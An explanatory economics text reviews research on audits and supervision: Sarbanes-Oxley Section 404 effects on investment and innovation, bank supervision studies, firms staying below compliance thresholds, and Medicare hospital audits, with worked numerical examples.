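Unlike most public officials, company managers can expect a bonus or a higher share price if a risky project succeeds. An audit could still make them more cautious if failure would also expose them to lawsuits. In the United States, researchers have debated this mainly in connection with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires managers to document and test the company's controls over financial reporting and publish an assessment of them. The outside auditor must attest to that assessment.

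### How Section 404 could change investment

A company must disclose a material weakness if its controls have a flaw that could let a significant error in the accounts go unnoticed. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (Albuquerque and Zhu, 2019) sets out the critics' argument that managers may avoid projects that make such a weakness more likely, because disclosing one can lead to lawsuits or a fall in the share price. For example, a company that starts selling in a new country will need new staff, contracts and software, and its existing controls may not catch mistakes in them.

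*Defensive Management* (Litvak, 2014) describes a wider set of drawbacks to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Managers may ask for outside opinions they do not need, or keep an inefficient way of working because a better one would require new controls for lawyers and accountants to review. Other parts of the Act could discourage risk-taking. Managers can lose bonuses and gains on stock options if the company has to correct its accounts. The Act also gave more power to independent directors, who risk a lawsuit if a bold project fails but often have little to gain if it succeeds.

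The opposite argument is that audit encourages risk-taking by making finance cheaper. Investors and lenders charge less for money when they trust the accounts, so if audited controls make the accounts more reliable, some projects that were too expensive to finance become worthwhile. Litvak also cites research by John, Litov and Yeung, who found that companies take more risk where investors have better legal protection. Their explanation is that a manager with expensive perks wants above all to keep the company alive, much as a lender does. Better protection leaves him with fewer perks to lose, so he has less reason to avoid risk.

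If a company weighs both effects, it will invest when

expected return > cost of finance + added chance of disclosing a weakness × cost of disclosing it

Suppose a project needs a $10 million loan for one year and earns $1.1 million on average. The project adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the company will have to disclose a weakness, which would cost the company $4 million. Lenders charge 10 percent interest, or 7 percent if they trust the company's controls.

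| | Interest | Expected cost of a weakness | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 404 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Section 404, lenders unimpressed | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Section 404, lenders reassured | $700,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

In this example, Section 404 stops the project if lenders ignore the audit and makes it more profitable if they respond to it. Even then, the managers might turn the project down, because the shareholders would receive most of the $200,000 while a disclosed weakness would hurt the managers' careers.

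### Comparisons with foreign companies

The Act covered every listed US company, so researchers first looked abroad for companies it had not affected. *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) found that several measures of risk-taking fell significantly in US companies relative to non-US ones after the Act. Litvak, who had read an early draft, reports that US companies cut spending on research and equipment and held more cash than British ones. Bargeron and colleagues considered the rules on internal controls only one likely cause, along with the larger role of independent directors and the greater liability of directors and officers.

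Their comparison has this form:

effect of the Act = change in US companies − change in foreign companies

This difference-in-differences estimate is misleading if other events around that time, such as the collapse of technology shares and the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, hit US companies harder than foreign ones. Albuquerque and Zhu re-examined the results using British and Canadian companies for comparison, and found that the decline had started in 1999, three years before Congress passed the Act.

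An invented example shows why the starting date matters. Suppose US companies invested 4 percentage points more of their assets than foreign companies in 1998, and this lead shrank by half a point every year until 2005. It would average 3.25 points from 1998 to 2001 and 1 point from 2003 to 2005. Researchers who compared only the two averages would conclude that the Act had reduced investment by 2.25 points, even though the trend did not change when the Act was passed. The early decline therefore makes the comparison poor evidence that the Act reduced investment, although the Act could still have had an effect, since investment might have recovered without it.

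Litvak used foreign companies in a different way. The Act applied to foreign companies whose shares traded on the major US exchanges, but exempted those whose shares traded only over the counter or among large institutions. She paired each company with a similar one from the same country that had no US listing, which gave her 340 pairs with a covered company and 591 with an exempt one. She then calculated

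effect of the Act = change in the gap between covered companies and their partners − change in the gap between exempt companies and their partners

The second term accounts for anything that affects foreign companies simply because US investors trade their shares. Between 2001 and 2003–2005, the share prices of covered companies became less volatile relative to those of exempt companies. Covered companies also held more cash and other short-term assets relative to their short-term debts and relied less on borrowing, although the fall in borrowing was clear only among fast-growing companies. Companies that had been riskier before the Act lost more of their market value after it.

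Litvak acknowledges that she cannot tell whether the fall in risk was good or bad, because companies may have taken too much risk before. Her results also concern the whole Act rather than Section 404 alone. The US regulator postponed Section 404 for foreign companies until 2006, after her main comparison ended, so at most she observed companies preparing for it. They may instead have been reacting to the Act's heavier penalties for false accounts.

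### Companies on either side of $75 million

Section 404 itself offered a better comparison, because it did not apply to all US companies at once. Companies whose public float (the market value of the shares held by outside investors) exceeded $75 million in 2002 had to comply from 2004. Those that remained below $75 million did not have to comply until the end of 2007. Albuquerque and Zhu compared companies just above the line with companies just below it:

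effect of Section 404 = (investment of companies above the line after 2004 − before) − (investment of companies below the line after 2004 − before)

Both groups consisted of small US companies, so they had lived through the same frauds and the same recession.

The sample covered 455 companies from 2002 to 2005. Companies that had to comply increased their total investment (capital spending plus research and development) more than the others did. There was no sign that they held more cash or that their share prices became less volatile. They also received larger bank loans and had to pledge less collateral, as we would expect if lenders trusted their accounts more.

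Companies could not have chosen their side of the $75 million line in 2002, because nobody knew then where it would be. Some small firms did deliberately stay below it later. A company below the line also had to remain there in 2003 and 2004 to keep its exemption. Companies that invested heavily were more likely to grow past it, which could have left mostly companies that invested little in the comparison group and made the complying companies look more active than they were. This is less of a concern because Albuquerque and Zhu obtained similar results with a regression discontinuity design.

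They argue that their result also gives reason to doubt that larger companies are harmed, because compliance costs weigh most heavily on small ones. That is reasonable for the direct costs, but a large company with many shareholders may face a greater risk from lawsuits.

Gao and Zhang (2019) used the same $75 million rule in *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* and reached a less favourable conclusion. Compared with exempt companies, those that had to comply with Section 404 obtained significantly fewer patents, and other patents cited theirs less often.

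| Researchers | Comparison group | Period | Outcome | Result for companies under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargeron and colleagues | Non-US companies | Before and after the Act | Several measures of risk-taking | Less risk |
| Litvak | Exempt foreign companies | 2001 against 2003–2005 | Share volatility, short-term assets, debt | Less risk |
| Albuquerque and Zhu | US companies just under $75 million | 2002–2005 | Investment, cash, share volatility | More investment, no clear fall in risk |
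| Gao and Zhang | US companies under $75 million | Before and after Section 404 took effect | Patents and citations | Fewer of both |

### How patents could fall while investment rises

The last two results in the table may both be right, because they concern different things. Albuquerque and Zhu's main measure adds research to capital spending. If a company cuts research from $5 million to $4 million and raises its spending on machinery from $5 million to $7 million, its total investment increases by $1 million, but its inventors have less money. A company could also keep the same research budget but move money from uncertain experiments to small improvements to existing products.

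Timing could contribute as well. Companies receive patents long after they do the research, and Albuquerque and Zhu's data end in 2005, so the data might barely show a fall in inventive work around 2004.

Both teams found that litigation risk matters. Albuquerque and Zhu found that investment rose more among complying companies with a lower risk, and Gao and Zhang found that patents fell more among those with a high risk. This supports the critics' explanation that managers fear the legal consequences of a weakness.

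The findings differ for companies that find it hard to raise money. In Albuquerque and Zhu's data, these companies invested more after Section 404, but in Gao and Zhang's data, their patents fell by more than other companies' did. Collateral might explain the difference. A bank can seize a machine if the borrower fails to pay, but it can do little with a half-finished experiment, so better loan terms would help a company buy equipment more than they would help it invent things. Compliance also uses cash that a company without easy credit might have spent on research. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A useful test would track investment and patents at the same companies over the same years, and measure research and capital spending separately.

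A fall in patents also doesn't necessarily mean that companies invented less. They can keep inventions secret, and SF Magazine's *Do Internal Controls Stifle Corporate Innovation* points out that better internal records could help managers pick the most promising projects to patent. But if managers had only stopped patenting weak ideas, the number of citations should have changed little.

Some of the harm could come from reporting duties more generally. *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (Fu, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) found that companies innovated less when they had to publish financial reports more often. But auditors may also help their clients innovate. *Do shared auditors facilitate follow-on innovation?* (Tian, Yan and Zuo, 2026) studied companies that use the same auditor as a patent's owner, and suggests that the shared auditor helps a client judge which published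 inventions are commercially worth building on. This is an association, however, and companies in related businesses may choose the same auditor for its expertise.

### Choosing an audit and being made to have one

Section 404 gave complying companies no choice, which may have limited how much lenders could learn from the audit. *Real Effects of the Audit Choice* (Kausar, Shroff and White, 2016) studied a rule change that freed some private companies from compulsory audits. Until then, lenders could not distinguish a company that would have paid for an audit anyway from one that had an audit only because the law required it. Once audits became voluntary, companies that continued them borrowed and invested more.

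Lenders already had audited accounts from these companies before the change. Afterwards, they also learned that the managers were willing to pay for scrutiny, which is the signalling motive that Hay and Cordery describe. Making audits compulsory can therefore improve accounts while removing some of the information that a voluntary audit gives. The result supports the claim that audits help companies obtain finance, but we cannot infer from it how much an additional compulsory audit would help.

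### Three studies of bank supervision

Financial auditors check how a company reports its risks, whereas bank supervisors try to limit the risks themselves. Three groups of researchers found cases where similar banks received different amounts of supervision.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied savings and loan associations, US lenders that mainly financed homes. In September 1983, the regional body responsible for these lenders in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at a few months' notice. Texas had wanted the move since the 1950s and got it once Arkansas's politicians lost influence in Congress, so the lenders' condition had little to do with it. According to an earlier draft by Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned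 rather than relocate. Almost all who stayed were clerks or junior assistants, and only two field supervisors remained to supervise nearly 500 lenders.

Examinations per lender fell by 28 percent, and most of the remaining ones lasted less than a day. Supervision stayed limited until early 1986, when other regions promised 250 staff for a six-week campaign of inspections. The researchers compared the change in risk among lenders in the five states with the change among lenders elsewhere under the same federal rules.

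*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared banks that ranked among the largest in their US Federal Reserve district with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. Supervisors in each of the twelve districts spend more time on the district's largest banks, so a bank with $20 billion in assets would receive more attention in a district where it ranked second than in one where it ranked twelfth. The five largest banks in a district receive 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than similarly sized banks outside the top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve.

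*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) examined surprise inspections of Italian mutual banks, which lend mostly to small and medium-sized local companies. Each year the Bank of Italy draws up a list of eligible banks, and an unpublished algorithm selects some of them for inspection. Before the inspections, the selected banks did not differ significantly from the other eligible banks. The researchers did not know how the algorithm had ranked the banks it did not select, so they could not fully check that the selection was as good as random.

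### Effects on risk

The loss of supervisors in the five US states led lenders there to take much more risk. They moved from home loans into commercial property, construction loans and subsidiaries that could do business the lenders themselves could not. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the share of assets in these riskier investments rose on average by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere, and that the difference reached about 7 points by the end of 1985. The difference stopped growing when the additional inspectors arrived.

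These lenders' reported capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer do, also rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets relative to other lenders. But they had made more use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, and without these items their capital ratio fell by about 1 point. The researchers estimate that the added risk led to about 24 more failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. They call this estimate naive because it assumes that risky investments raised the likelihood of failure by as much in the five states as elsewhere.

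An oil boom and bust in the region could have caused some of this. But lenders in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and leaving out Texas made almost no difference to the results. Commercial banks in the same five states, which had different supervisors, did not take more risk than commercial banks elsewhere. The evidence comes from a single event in one region, so it cannot rule out every local influence that affected only savings and loans.

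Among the large US banks, the difference in supervision was much smaller, but more supervision again went with less risk. According to a 2019 version of the research by Hirtle and colleagues, banks near the top of their district had a share of loans in serious arrears roughly 15 to 25 percent lower than their matches did, and their earnings varied less. The researchers associate 20 percent more supervisory hours with 9 to 10 percent less variation in earnings, about the same gain in safety as from an additional 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The difference was larger when the banking industry was in trouble. However, a leading local bank may also face less competition and so have less need to take risks. Hirtle and colleagues tried to allow for this but concede that it could explain part of the result.

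In Italy, by contrast, reported bad loans rose by about 3.6 percent within three months of an inspection. That was too soon for new lending to have gone wrong. The inspected banks had to admit losses they had concealed. One way to conceal a loss is known as evergreening. Suppose a bank has lent €1 million to a furniture maker that can no longer pay its €60,000 interest. The bank can lend it another €60,000, take the money back as interest, and record a healthy loan of €1.06 million. The bank then looks safe, but it has lent more to a customer who will probably never repay.

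A bad-loan figure can therefore rise because a bank takes more risk or because it stops hiding losses, so the increase in Italy is weak evidence of whether banks became safer. The inspected banks also raised more capital from their owners, and their loans to new customers were less risky than before, which is better evidence that they became safer.

### Effects on growth and profits

Savings and loans that lost their supervisors grew 15 to 21 percent more than others over about two years. Close supervision would presumably have prevented much of this growth, and the failures that followed suggest that a good deal of it was worth preventing. Kandrac and Schlusche think managers may have wanted to grow quickly to hide poor results, raise their own pay or gamble on recovery.

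Hirtle and colleagues found that more closely supervised large banks did not grow significantly more slowly or earn meaningfully different profits. The contrast with the savings and loans is less surprising given that the large banks all had regular supervision and differed only in the amount, whereas supervision in the five states had almost disappeared.

Supervision could still be expensive without reducing profits, because a bank that spends more on risk management may lose less on bad loans. Hirtle and colleagues cite a study by Rezende and Wu in which banks that had to be examined more often had higher profits and smaller loan losses. They also cite work suggesting that banks became riskier and less profitable when the closure of local offices left their supervisors further away.

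### Effects on lending

Inspected banks in Italy reduced their risk mainly by refusing borrowers unlikely to repay, rather than by lending less to everyone, which would have hurt sound borrowers. They cut credit to failing companies by about 66 percent relative to uninspected banks, and moved some of the money to healthier and new customers. Passalacqua and colleagues compared inspected and uninspected banks that lent to the same companies, so a fall in a company's own demand for credit could not explain the difference. The inspected banks' total lending fell by about 2.3 percent and returned to its earlier level after seven quarters.

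The researchers first classed a company as failing if an inspected bank had reclassified its loans as bad, which gives the bank an obvious reason to stop lending to it. They reached the same conclusion with other measures of a company's health. Healthy companies that depended more on inspected banks later hired and invested more. Inspections reduced local employment at first, as failing companies closed, but the effect became positive after two years.

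The large US banks that received more attention from supervisors did not lend significantly less than the similar banks they were matched with, though some earlier studies that Hirtle and colleagues review found slower loan growth when supervisors applied tougher standards. Total lending can be a misleading measure of risk, because the mix of loans can also change. At the savings and loans, property and construction loans became a larger share of the portfolio at the expense of ordinary home loans.

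Recent work from Brazil supports the Italian findings. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) found that after the central bank acted on problems its supervisory software had flagged, banks corrected inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and tightened credit to less creditworthy companies.

Demartis (2026) compared two ways supervisors examined commercial property loans at large euro area banks between 2020 and 2024. After on-site inspections, which examine a bank in depth, banks set aside more money against losses on these loans and continued to do so. After remote reviews, which cover more banks but are less intrusive, banks also set aside more money immediately, but the increase did not last. Supervisors choose which banks to inspect, so differences between the banks may explain part of this result. Setting money aside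 prepares a bank for losses on existing loans, but does not show that it has become more careful about new ones.

### Why supervisors can reduce risks that auditors accept

A financial auditor has no reason to object to a risky investment that the accounts describe correctly. A drug company can put all its money into one untested molecule and still receive a clean opinion. Section 404 does not change this, because it concerns the reliability of the figures, and reliable figures may even help the company raise more money for the investment. Bank supervisors, by contrast, assess whether a bank might fail, and they do so on behalf of people who would lose from the failure without having shared in the profits.

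Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets, funded by $4 million of its owners' money and $96 million of insured deposits. It can make an investment that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $12 million.

| | Success | Failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$10 million | −$4 million | +$3 million |
| Deposit insurer | $0 | −$8 million | −$4 million |
| Both together | +$10 million | −$12 million | −$1 million |

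The owners want the investment even though it loses money on average, because the insurer would pay most of the loss if it failed. An audit that described the investment accurately to shareholders would not change their minds. If a supervisor made the owners put in $12 million of their own money, they would turn the investment down because they would bear the whole loss themselves.

This incentive may not fully explain the increase in risk after the supervisors left Little Rock. It is strongest for lenders with little capital, yet Kandrac and Schlusche found that such lenders increased their risk no more than better capitalised ones. Some managers may have entered a business they did not understand, with nobody to question them.

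Supervisors can also insist on changes. Federal Reserve supervisors usually begin by confidentially telling a bank to correct a problem by a certain date. If the bank does not comply, they can make the matter public, impose fines, or restrict the bank's growth, dividends and acquisitions. Italian inspectors can make a bank reclassify a loan on the spot, and in the most serious cases can recommend that the authorities take control of the bank. After inspections in Italy, board members were more likely to leave and banks hired more staff to monitor lending. An auditor who finds a bad loan can demand that the accounts show it, and can qualify the audit opinion if the accounts leave it out, but cannot order the bank to stop lending to the customer.

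The American savings and loans had both kinds of examiner. One group, employed from Washington, checked the books for breaches of technical rules but had no authority to request corrections. The other, employed by the regional body, could judge whether a loan was sound and press the board to act. The move to Dallas removed nearly all of the second group, and the first group also carried out fewer examinations. The rise in risk fits the view that the power to compel changes matters, but the reduced checking of the books could also explain it. No study described here directly compares audit and supervision in otherwise similar companies.

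The power to compel banks to make corrections does little if supervisors seldom visit or hesitate to act. Kandrac and Schlusche cite research on US banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining. It found that banks put off corrections until the stricter supervisor arrived. Nesti (2025) discusses an International Monetary Fund review of 60 assessments of national supervision made between 2012 and 2023. The review found that on-site inspection was the second most common weakness among supervisory techniques in advanced economies, partly because supervisors lacked staff and rarely inspected smaller banks.

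## What audits cost and how organisations stay below the threshold

Audited organisations bear much of the burden of an audit. They may pay the auditor's fee, and their staff spend time finding documents and answering questions. They may also need new record-keeping systems, and decisions may have to wait until the paperwork is complete. Fees are the easiest of these burdens to measure, and delay is the hardest. In Punjab, the cost of slow approvals was visible only in the prices that offices paid for ordinary goods.

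### Why small organisations pay more

Some of these costs hardly depend on a company's size. A company with 50 employees has to learn the same rules as one with 5,000, and its software may cost nearly as much to install. In this invented example, each type of cost has a fixed part and a part that grows with sales.

| Yearly cost | Fixed part | Added per $1 million of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | $100,000 | $500 |
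| Staff time | $60,000 | $300 |
| Record-keeping system | $80,000 | $200 |
| Delayed decisions | $0 | $500 |
| Total | $240,000 | $1,500 |

A company with sales of $20 million would pay $270,000 for an audit, and one with sales of $2 billion would pay $3.24 million. If both make a profit of 5 percent of sales before audit costs, the audit costs the small company 27 percent of its profit and the large one about 3 percent.

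Lawmakers often exempt small organisations for this reason, but a sharp threshold gives those just below it a reason not to grow. Suppose audits are compulsory only for companies with sales of at least $20 million. A company with sales of $19.9 million earns $995,000. If its sales rise to $20.5 million, it earns $1,025,000 before the audit but only about $754,000 after paying for it. Its owners would be worse off than before until sales reached about $25.5 million. A company that doubles its sales every two years will soon reach that level, but one growing by 2 percent a year would need more than 12 years. The threshold therefore holds back mainly slow-growing companies, unless the audit also brings them benefits such as cheaper loans.

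### Fees and company value near $75 million

The US securities regulator let companies with a public float under $75 million delay compliance with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although the Act itself did not exempt small companies. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, as the law intended, but compliance was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. An early version of the paper found that audit fees had effectively doubled, according to a blog by the accounting firm Sequence Inc.

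A yearly fee can reduce a company's value by many times its amount, because investors expect the company to pay it every year. If a company has to pay an extra $400,000 a year indefinitely and investors want a 10 percent return, its value falls by $4 million, which is over 5 percent of a $75 million float.

Some companies had already adjusted their size by 2004, when the rule took effect, which could have distorted the comparison. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, explains that Iliev dealt with this by using each company's float in 2002, before anyone had a reason to manipulate it. The sample had only 301 companies, and the results concern the first year of compliance, when companies had the most to set up. Share prices also reflect only investors' gains and losses, so they leave out any benefit to employees or suppliers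 from more reliable accounts.

### How companies stayed small

The regulator extended the delay several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies under $75 million from the auditor's attestation. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies tried to stay below the threshold. The 806 exempt companies in the study invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, compared both with 485 companies that had to comply and with their own earlier behaviour. If exempt companies held back investment to keep their exemption, this could explain part of the investment gap that Albuquerque and Zhu found between complying and exempt companies.

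Because companies calculate their float on a single day, the last business day of their second financial quarter, they can also try to push the share price down briefly. Dharmapala reports that the exempt companies in the comparison released more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* also found that companies near the threshold temporarily reduced their market value, and were more likely to do so if they had a powerful chief executive. A company that does this loses less than one that cancels an investment, but it misleads anyone who sells shares at the lower price.

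### How researchers measure bunching

If many companies hold their size down, there will be unusually many just below the threshold. Economists call this bunching, and measure it as

excess companies = companies just below the threshold − companies expected there without the rule

Researchers cannot observe the expected number, so they estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers of companies further from the threshold. They can also use the distribution of company sizes in years when the rule did not apply.

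Dharmapala collected public float figures from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015, with one observation per company per year. Between 2003 and 2015, 1,272 observations had a float from $66 million up to $75 million. This was 151 more than the curve predicted, or about 12 a year. The curve predicted about 125 observations for each $1 million of float in this range, so the excess equals the number expected in a range of about $1.2 million. Under simplifying assumptions, this means that companies were willing to reduce their float by up to $1.2 million to avoid the rules.

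Companies did not detectably bunch at $75 million before the Act, so an unrelated reason for the bunching is unlikely. Almost all the bunching occurred between 2003 and 2009. It may have faded because compliance became cheaper after the body that oversees US auditors introduced a simpler standard in 2007, apparently to reduce costs.

Bunching just below a threshold can show that a rule makes some companies hold their size down, and that the people who control them expect to lose by crossing it. It cannot show that shareholders would lose, because executives may want to avoid scrutiny. It also cannot separate the effects of rules that share a threshold. For example, companies below $75 million had more time to file their reports, and from 2008 could also disclose less in them.

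Little bunching does not prove that compliance is cheap either. A company that would save $300,000 a year by staying small will still grow past the threshold if it would otherwise lose $500,000 in business. Dharmapala nevertheless thinks the modest bunching casts doubt on claims that these rules are very expensive, because other research suggests that companies can manage their float without prohibitive cost.

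### Putting a price on compliance

In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) used bunching to estimate compliance costs in dollars. They found bunching below all three US thresholds they examined, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million of float. In a 2022 draft, Ewens and colleagues report no bunching in years when a rule did not apply, or at comparison values where no rule began.

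Ewens and colleagues found that companies reduced their float mainly by replacing shares with debt. Suppose a company with a float of $77 million could borrow $2 million and buy back enough shares to get just below $75 million. If the extra debt would cost $200,000 in interest and added risk, and its managers are undecided about borrowing, then complying with the rules must also cost about $200,000. Ewens and colleagues estimated how far such undecided companies were from each threshold, and took the cost of excess debt from earlier research. They then extended the result to other companies using data on how much of the compliance cost is fixed.

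"Regulatory Costs of Being Public: Evidence from Bunching Estimation" estimates that disclosure and governance rules, which cover much more than audits, cost the median US public company a total of 4.1 percent of its market value. The paper's 2022 draft puts the yearly cost of tighter internal control at 0.9 percent of the median company's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

Dharmapala objects that the calculation depends on strong assumptions, including that companies manage their float entirely through debt. If excess debt costs half as much as assumed, the estimated compliance cost falls by half. Ewens and colleagues report that companies near the thresholds did not change their operations or the share of stock held by insiders, but Gao and colleagues found that companies near $75 million changed both. The two teams used different periods and comparison groups, which may explain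 part of the disagreement.

Private companies also commonly avoid thresholds. European countries base these on assets, sales and employees. Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, estimate that at least 8 percent of companies near the thresholds for publishing an income statement reduced their size to avoid publishing one. On average, these companies gave up more than 6 percent of their assets. They were more likely to shrink if the published figures could help a competitor. Companies avoided compulsory audits to a similar extent, although an audit need not reveal anything to competitors.

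### Leaving public reporting

A listed company can avoid Section 404 altogether by "going dark", meaning it stops reporting to the securities regulator while investors can still trade its shares. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?*, 198 US companies went dark in 2003, up from 67 the year before. *Why do firms go dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) attributes most of this increase to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

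Share prices fell sharply when these companies went dark, although savings on compliance alone should have raised them. Leuz and colleagues found that many of the companies were in financial distress or had poor prospects, so investors may have taken the decision as a sign of trouble. The study also found evidence that controlling insiders wanted to escape scrutiny and protect benefits that other shareholders did not receive, especially where governance was weak. Marosi and Massoud (2007), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, also found that compliance costs were an important reason, and that companies were more likely to go dark if insiders owned a larger share of them. The companies that leave may therefore include some that outside investors most need to watch.

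Going dark differs from going private, where a buyer takes over the public's shares. Ewens and colleagues found that compliance costs had no significant effect on decisions to go private, perhaps because a listed company has already paid for its new systems and cannot recover the money. Companies that are not yet listed can still avoid this expense, and the study found that higher costs did make young companies less likely to go public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act itself had a tiny effect, however. Ewens and colleagues calculate that without it, the yearly chance of a company backed by venture capital going public after 2000 would have been 0.96 percent instead of 0.95 percent. Many of these companies were small enough to be exempt.

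### Hospital audits under Medicare

The studies of thresholds measure what companies do to avoid audits, but a full assessment must also measure the benefits. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2024) measures both for audits of US hospitals under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed sum for each inpatient stay, however short, so brief stays are very profitable. In 2011 it directed private auditing firms to look for unnecessary admissions. The firms kept 9 to 12.5 percent of the money they reclaimed.

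Four firms each covered one region, and some audited much more than others. Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional border. Auditors choose hospitals where they expect errors, so she predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state. Where auditors examined one more admission in every hundred in 2011, hospitals admitted about 2 percent fewer Medicare patients by 2012. Most of the drop was in stays of two days or less. Admissions stayed lower in 2014 and 2015, although audits had become much less frequent.

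The table gives the money involved for one hospital, up to 2015, for each additional percentage point of admissions audited in 2011.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Medicare's cost of running the audits | $88,000 |
| Payments reclaimed from the hospital | $232,000 |
| Payments avoided because of fewer admissions | about $1,850,000 |
| The hospital's added administrative costs | $455,000 |

Medicare therefore saved about $24 for every dollar it spent, and 89 percent of the savings came from deterrence. Counting only reclaimed payments would have put the savings at less than $3 per dollar. These figures account for a settlement in which Medicare returned much of the money it had reclaimed. Without that settlement, the savings would have been $29 per dollar.

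Only part of the money Medicare saves is a gain to society, because the rest would have been profit for the hospital. If a hospital receives $6,000 for a stay that costs it $3,500 to provide, cancelling the stay saves Medicare $6,000 but frees only $3,500 worth of staff time and supplies. Based on the figures in the table, the audits cost Medicare and the hospital a total of $543,000. The benefit to society covered that cost if the avoided admissions freed resources worth at least about 30 percent of the avoided payments and patients came to no harm.

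To look for harm, Shi used a 2013 Medicare rule that stopped auditors from questioning whether a stay was necessary if the patient's time in hospital included two midnights. A 26-hour stay was therefore protected from such an audit if the patient arrived at 11 p.m., but not if the patient arrived at 1 a.m. Shi compared patients who came to Florida emergency departments in the three hours before and after midnight. Once the rule applied, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit those who came after midnight, and correspondingly more likely to keep them under observation without formally admitting them.

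These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Among moderately ill patients, admissions fell by as much as 25 percent, also with no detectable rise in return visits. This suggests that most of the avoided admissions had little medical value. But return visits are an incomplete measure of health, and Shi could not track deaths in the Florida records. She found no effect on deaths in a separate analysis of Medicare claims, but considers that result only suggestive because the claims do not reliably identify emergency visits. Hospitals also kept many of the Florida patients under observation, so the fall in admissions may overstate the resources freed.

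### When compliance spending is waste

Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Their administrative costs rose in 2011 and fell back after about a year, even though audits continued. Shi concludes that hospitals mostly paid for one-off improvements, since copying records and arguing with auditors should have kept costs high for longer. Hospitals that faced more audits were also more likely to install or upgrade software that checks whether a patient needs to be admitted. The response to the midnight rule came mostly from hospitals that already had this software.

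A one-off expense can also be wasteful. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, a third of hospitals said they had installed tracking software in response to the audits. Software that only tracks auditors' requests and deadlines doesn't improve doctors' decisions. Paying a nurse every year to review doubtful admissions, however, could be exactly what the audit was meant to achieve. A better test is whether the spending would improve the organisation's work even if no auditor saw the result.

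Some spending fails this test but is still necessary. In 2011, 57 percent of the auditors' manual reviews found no payment error, yet hospitals still had to supply the records. Such reviews serve a purpose, because auditors who examined only those certain to have offended would deter nobody else. Governments should keep the cost of these reviews as low as they can without making audits easy to evade. The money companies spend on staying below a threshold is harder to justify, because it improves neither their accounts nor anyone's ability to check them.

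A hospital that buys better software bears the cost while Medicare receives most of the savings, so the hospital may reasonably see the purchase as a burden even if the public would consider it a good investment. Governments can pay for such investments themselves. When Texas moved its food benefits to electronic payment, it reimbursed shops that had to buy electronic cash registers. Such payments reduce the fixed cost that burdens small organisations, without exempting them from the check.

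## How audit changes what organisations publish

Companies that deregister their shares no longer have to file audited accounts with the regulator. Those that keep reporting must still decide how much to say beyond what the law requires. Audit encourages honest organisations to say more, because people are more likely to believe a claim that an outsider can check. But it also discourages disclosure, because critics and regulators can use the check against the organisation if the claim turns out to be wrong.

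Suppose a chemical company emits 30 percent less than the law allows. Without an audit, neighbours may dismiss the figure as advertising, so the company gains little by publishing it. With an audit, they believe the figure, but they will also ask questions if the auditors later find that emissions have risen. The company could avoid those questions by publishing nothing, or by saying only that it takes air quality seriously, which no auditor can disprove.

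### Why silence can fail

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when organisations with good news publish it, all the others can come under pressure to publish theirs, an effect called unravelling. Suppose five companies are worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 million. Each manager knows what his own company is worth and wants investors to value it as highly as possible. He can publish the true figure or stay silent, but he cannot lie. Investors know the five values but not which company has which, so they value each silent company at the average for all the silent companies.

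| Companies still silent | Investors' estimate of each | Companies that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | $30 million | $40 million and $50 million |
| $10, $20 and $30 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| $10 and $20 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | None |

Investors end up knowing what every company is worth, even though no law required anyone to publish. Grossman and Milgrom also allowed managers in their models to be vague, as long as what they said was true. A manager who announces that his company is worth "at least $10 million" gains nothing, because investors assume he would have named a higher minimum if he could.

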